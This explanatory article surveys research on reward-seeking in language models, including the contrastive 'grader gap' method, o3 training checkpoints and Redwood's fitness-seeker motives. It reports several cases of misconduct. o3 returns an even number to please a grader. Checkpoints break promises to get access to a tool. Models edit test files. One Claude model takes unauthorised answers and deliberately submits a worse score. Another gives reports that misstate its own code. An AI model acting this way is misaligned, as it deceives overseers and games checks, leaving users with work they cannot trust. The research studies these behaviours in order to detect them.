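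*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares this to a well-known game-playing agent. Its designers rewarded it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than to seek the coin, a difference its training scores could not reveal.

The team comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The boat that circled for points does not qualify, because it had no concept of a grader. The definition is otherwise broad. The grader can be a program that scores answers in training, a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. The model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or only as a means,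 for example to avoid retraining.

### What models write about their graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about graders. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned 4.

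A model's written reasoning about its grader is a poor measure of reward-seeking. On a set of tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without writing about the grader. Even when a model writes about its grader, the reasoning often does not lead clearly to its actions.

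Putting the conflict in the prompt also means that a capable model may recognise the test. One model sided with the users on the grounds that graders would reward this, and so gave the same answer as a model that simply cared about the users.

Some versions of o3 also searched for and read the grading script in up to a third of samples on these tests. This shows attention to the grader, but a programmer might also read the tests to learn what counts as a finished job.

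### Two copies of one model

Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes by training it further, without putting anything in its prompt. They use thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, all set in a world where the belief is true. In one transcript of a company meeting, a speaker explains that OpenAI's chief regards double quotation marks in code as a matter of core values. The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers. They never show an AI acting on that information, because the model might then just imitate that AI.

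Instilling a single belief about what graders reward is not enough to test whether a model pursues reward. A model that learns that graders reward double quotation marks may use them for its users' sake, assuming that users like them too. This kind of inference spoiled the early trials. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style, and adopted it because it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law.

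In the final method, the documents give the grader an opponent with the reverse preference. The opponent is the users, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented EU regulation that the researchers expected to matter least. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers some feature and the opponent prefers its alternative, and a second copy learns the opposite. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the difference between the copies the "grader gap":

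grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the feature when the opponent prefers it)

The features are choices of programming style with no right answer: double or single quotation marks, two ways of building a list, and whether code handles errors gracefully or stops at once.

Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The grader gap is then 30 percentage points. If the model simply tended to use double quotation marks, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be 0. If it followed the users' preferences instead of the grader's, the gap would be negative.

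Percentage points are a misleading unit when a feature is already very common or very rare, because its rate has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a rate of p, when they average over several tests. In log-odds, the invented rise from 40% to 70% is 1.25, and a rise from 90% to 98% is 1.69.

### Checking the method on known cases

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. One version learned to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified all three on short programming tasks. For example, when choosing how to build lists, the version that learned to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

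On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version, not the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and this training had worked least well. Their explanation is plausible, since the training did shift the gap towards users. But it means that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence than the size of the gap in either one.

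Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided an independent check. Redwood trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming problems and rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. After this training, the average grader gap on the list-building feature rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b was quicker to learn to seek reward than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

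The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something more general than one trick. The result for Kimi is harder to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and it is not obvious why another company's model would respond to either.

### o3 during training

In the main experiment, researchers tracked o3 through a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They took four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages), made 36 altered copies of each, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

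Whenever the grader was one of the two parties, the average gap in its favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and EU law, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on a test about promises, but two of the other main tests gave mixed results. Højmark and colleagues examined several possible explanations for the growth, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or that they reason for longer and so have more chance to recall them. They found that none adequately accounted for it. But these results come from a single training run, and from checkpoints that lacked the safety training a model normally receives before release.

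### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers wrote a second set of documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

The model then received a programming job that required a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool, so it could finish the job only by breaking its word. The share of attempts in which it did so was:

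| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. But when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its word in most attempts, even though the leadership in that version wanted the task finished.

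In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against lying and considered admitting that it could not do the job. It then reasoned that graders usually check whether the work is complete, made the promise and used the tool.

A second test put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator. Its beliefs about the grader again made little difference early in training and a large difference late. Both tests resemble the situations in the documents, which probably made the beliefs easy to recall. The researchers found that models did not always recall them while working on a task, and they suspect that complex settings make recall less reliable. The size of the effect in ordinary work is therefore uncertain.

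### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic looks for related signs in its Claude models and reports them in the system cards it publishes with new models. Højmark and colleagues summarise several of these findings. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". For Claude Opus 4.8, from May, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

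Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a test of whether awareness of a grader influenced what the model did. Unwritten reasoning about graders had become more common over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of a grader, the model showed fewer of the habits that graders encouraged, and its reward fell. The changes were mostly in style and presentation, and suppression did not lead to any serious misbehaviour. In most cases, the awareness appeared to be a passive belief that somebody would grade the work.

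Anthropic's newest card, from November, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic scored how strongly the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 showed such a link in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit was a test, so the model was often right to think it was being tested. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of what the model would have done if it had not thought so.

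In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line explaining that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one task. It also leaves open why Fable 5.2 cheated less. The model may have inferred from the line that a grader would punish cheating, or just that the people running the task did not want it. The contrasting documents in the o3 experiments were meant to remove this kind of ambiguity.

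On most of peralice's other tasks, Fable 5.2 hardly seemed to cheat. Its accounts of its work were so convincing that peralice at first suspected that the grader's flags were false alarms. Looking more closely, peralice found that some of the accounts gave slightly different numbers from those in the model's code, and that the differences affected what the solutions did.

### Reward, reinforcement or deployment

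Models that follow a grader may still want different things. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the researcher Alex Mallen uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives that aim at being selected by training, or at something very close to it. One model might want a high reward on the current episode. Another might want strong reinforcement for the single action it is taking. Policy-gradient training reinforces an action according to the return counted from that action onwards:

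return on the action at time t = r_t + γ × r_{t+1} + γ² × r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at time t, and γ discounts later rewards. A third model might aim to be the one that does the work after deployment, even if that means giving up reward now.

These motives may produce the same behavior in ordinary training. Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, so a model that wants reinforcement for each action behaves exactly like one that wants reward for the episode. A model that wants to be deployed will also collect reward, as long as developers use reward to choose which models to deploy. The grader gap therefore cannot distinguish between the three motives.

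Mallen argues that such motives are plausible because each is a simple goal that works in every training task. A "schemer", which seeks reward only to protect some long-term goal, needs an extra step of reasoning. Since that step never improves its score, that reasoning might fade during training.

The motives lead to different behaviour when a model can control its own reward. Mallen proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its parameters and training inside an isolated computer system. The idealised predictions are:

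| What the model wants | What it does with the offer |
|---|---|
| Reward on this episode | Sets the reward to its maximum, even if the developers will then refuse to deploy it |
| Reinforcement of its current action | Sets the maximum for that action, with no reason of its own to reward earlier actions that helped |
| Deployment | Declines, so that the developers notice nothing wrong |
| To do the task | Declines, as Turner's trash-collecting robot would |

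Taking the reward is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but declining it is only weak evidence that there is none, because a schemer would also decline, and so might a reward-seeker that did not believe the offer. Training a model to pass the test could make matters worse, because the model might learn only to distrust such offers. Mallen also worries that developers who keep removing visible reward-seekers will end up with models that want to be deployed and hide it.

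A model that wants reinforcement only for its current action may be safer, because it could hardly take over the world in one action. It would have to keep working toward the takeover in later actions, and once it controlled the reward, it could reinforce only the action it was taking then and none of the earlier ones. But Mallen does not put much trust in this protection, since the model could reinforce the earlier actions too while giving up almost nothing.

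These models differ from Ring and Orseau's reward agent, which protects its reward channel for as long as it expects to need it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that many of them would be easy to satisfy, because developers could grant the reward in exchange for good conduct. One copy would also readily report another's misbehaviour if rewarded for it. The more immediate risk is that the models would do good work only where somebody could check it. This would be especially harmful in safety research, where checking is hard. The essay predicts that the danger of takeover would return with far more capable models, since force might become the most reliable way for them to get even modest things they want.

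### Would any of these models count as reward optimizers?

Turner's reward optimizer reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. The experiments on programming style did not test that choice, because a program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark. A model that gave only slightly more weight to its grader's preferences than to its users' could still follow the grader almost every time. The gap shows whose preference the model follows when the choice affects nothing else, but not how much the model would give up for a higher score.

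The promise test comes closer, because the late checkpoint gave up the task for something it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, the reward and the task required the same action. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of attempts and left the job undone, against the leadership's wishes. But a model may keep a promise for other reasons, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that their documents made honesty more prominent in both versions.

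In the clearest case of a model choosing reward over the task, o3 answered 4 to a user who wanted an odd number. This is one selected transcript, and the model could have taken the grader's preference for an instruction, since it was in the prompt. Even on tests that the researchers built to provoke reward-seeking, only 39–42% of transcripts contained an action aimed at the grader, well below the 70% in Turner's prediction.

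Turner also requires that the model learned its preference from standard reinforcement learning and tries to influence the signal itself. The o3 checkpoints probably learned to defer to graders that way, but they could not change their reward in these tests. Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b is a better candidate, since it edited its own tests and had a very large grader gap. To check that it still cheated after reading the documents, Højmark and colleagues gave it problems with an extra test that no honest program could pass. But it could tamper with that test and still write a correct program, so it never had to give up the task. To meet Turner's definition, it would have to choose a high score for unfinished work over a low score for finished work, across many kinds of task.
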